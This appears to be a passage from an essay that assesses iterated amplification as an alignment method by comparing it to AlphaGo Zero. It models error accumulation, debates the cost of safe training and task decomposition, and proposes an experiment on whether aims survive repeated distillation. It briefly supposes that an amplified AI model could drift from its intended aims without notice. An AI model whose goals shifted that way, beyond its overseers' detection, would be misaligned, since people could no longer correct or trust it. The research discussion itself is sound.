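Permutation powering shows how errors could build up. Suppose that distillation makes 1 percent of answers wrong at each level, that these errors are independent, and that one wrong subanswer makes the result wrong. Five levels are enough for powers up to 63, and each answer relies on two from the level below. The model is then right 99 percent of the time at the first level, 97 percent at the second, 93 percent at the third, 86 percent at the fourth and 73 percent at the fifth. The 2018 experiments show a mild form of this pattern. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than the model was one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers at once.

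AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, replies that distillation in AlphaGo Zero also loses something, but the program still improves because the next search gains back more than distillation lost. On this view, distillation can be imperfect as long as the next amplification can repair the damage.

In a simple model, each distillation adds an error d and each amplification removes a fraction r of the existing error. The total error then levels off at d/r, which is 5 percent if d is 1 percent and r is 20 percent. If amplification removes no error, the total keeps growing.

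In Go, later positions and finished games expose many errors, but in amplification the person has to notice them. One proposed safeguard is to give each subquestion to several copies of the model and take the majority answer. If three copies err independently, a 1 percent error rate falls to 0.03 percent. But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error they all share. A subtle change in the model's aims is likely to be a shared error.

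### What would safe training cost?

Even if safe distillation is possible, it may produce weaker systems than unrestricted training. The same commenter argued that a developer who accepts any network that performs well has more to choose from than one who accepts only networks that people can trust. The commenter guessed that building an aligned system this way had a 5 percent chance of taking at most twice as long as building an unrestricted one, a 30 percent chance of taking at most ten times as long, and a 60 percent chance of taking at most a hundred times as long. If those guesses are right, careful developers would fall behind unless governments restrained the others.

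The commenter based these numbers on intuition and knew of no strong evidence either way. Christiano was more hopeful. In another 2017 post, quoted in the discussion, he gave a chance of perhaps as high as 50 percent that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents of one common type. Hubinger expects imitating people to be competitive for work that is mainly reasoning and decisions, but less so for skills such as fine motor control.

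The factor of two in the 2018 experiments is weak evidence in this dispute, because it covers only the computation used to generate targets for small tasks and doesn't include safety checks on the trained model. Running the finished model needn't take extra computation, though, because it no longer consults copies of itself.

### What if a task doesn't split?

Some problems may need one mind to consider every part at once. Hubinger gives the example of intuitive flashes of insight. If a hard problem requires them and a tree of people can't reproduce them, iterated amplification will fail on that problem however long it runs.

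Christiano and colleagues answer that the split need not be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, the result is still a useful target, and the next round starts from the improved model. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not be easy to do in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and rival interests to protect, which the copies do not.

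This answer is persuasive for tasks where some way of splitting them helps a little at every level of difficulty, but it doesn't show that most important tasks are like that. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) assumes the opposite. It leaves the task whole and divides the checking by expertise, so each specialist only needs to rule out answers within their own field.

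If splitting works, and a tree of ordinary people can solve problems that none of them understands, then much of the tree's ability comes from how they interact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the proposal, argues that if an arrangement can make a very intelligent system from parts of modest intelligence, the system might also fail to be well-meaning even though its parts are. Hubinger hopes the tree stays safe because people do all the thinking in it and others can control what those people do. No experiment has tested either view at a scale where it would matter.

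### Did Christiano describe AlphaGo Zero correctly?

According to a later forum post, Christiano misdescribes AlphaGo Zero in two places. He writes that it learns its policy and value functions by supervised learning and, "once we have these two functions", picks moves with tree search. This sounds like the 2016 AlphaGo, which trained its networks first and added search for matches. He also describes the amplification step as search plus "a rollout to see who wins", although AlphaGo Zero's search has no rollouts (playouts).

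In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues list the absence of rollouts among the main differences from earlier versions, which supports the critic on this point. Christiano may have been thinking of the self-play games, which do continue to a result, but his sentence is about the amplification step.

The other complaint is partly right. AlphaGo Zero starts with a policy and a value, both with random weights, and it searches throughout training. But "supervised learning" is a fair name for the weight updates, which fit the network to recorded targets, even though Silver and colleagues call the whole procedure reinforcement learning. Christiano's next sentences also describe the loop correctly: the policy is trained to match a search that gets stronger as the policy improves.

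The core of the argument depends only on that loop, so neither correction undermines it. The mistake about rollouts does affect how close the analogy is. Most simulations end with the network's own estimate rather than a finished game scored by the rules, though the network is trained to predict the results of finished games. Amplification with a person also relies on the model's own answers, so in this respect the two are more alike than Christiano's description suggests. But amplification with a person has nothing that corresponds to the game results.

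### Which half of the analogy the Go evidence supports

The Go results strongly support the claim about capability. DeepMind's team measured both how much search improves on the network alone and how much the network itself improves by copying the search.

They did not measure whether the loop preserves aims, and AlphaGo Zero had none to preserve at the start, when its network played at random. It came to play for a win because finished games, scored by the rules, kept correcting its value estimates. Since the rules supplied the objective in every game, its success doesn't show that a loop without such an outside source would carry an objective from one model to the next. The nearest evidence from board games suggests that it might not, since Braun's chess program became worse at finishing won games when search estimates replaced too many real results.

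Testing the other half would require an experiment in which the aims could be lost. Researchers could record people's preferences, train a model by amplification from those people for many rounds without showing it the records, and then search, as Wang's team did with KataGo, for questions on which the final model departs from the recorded preferences.
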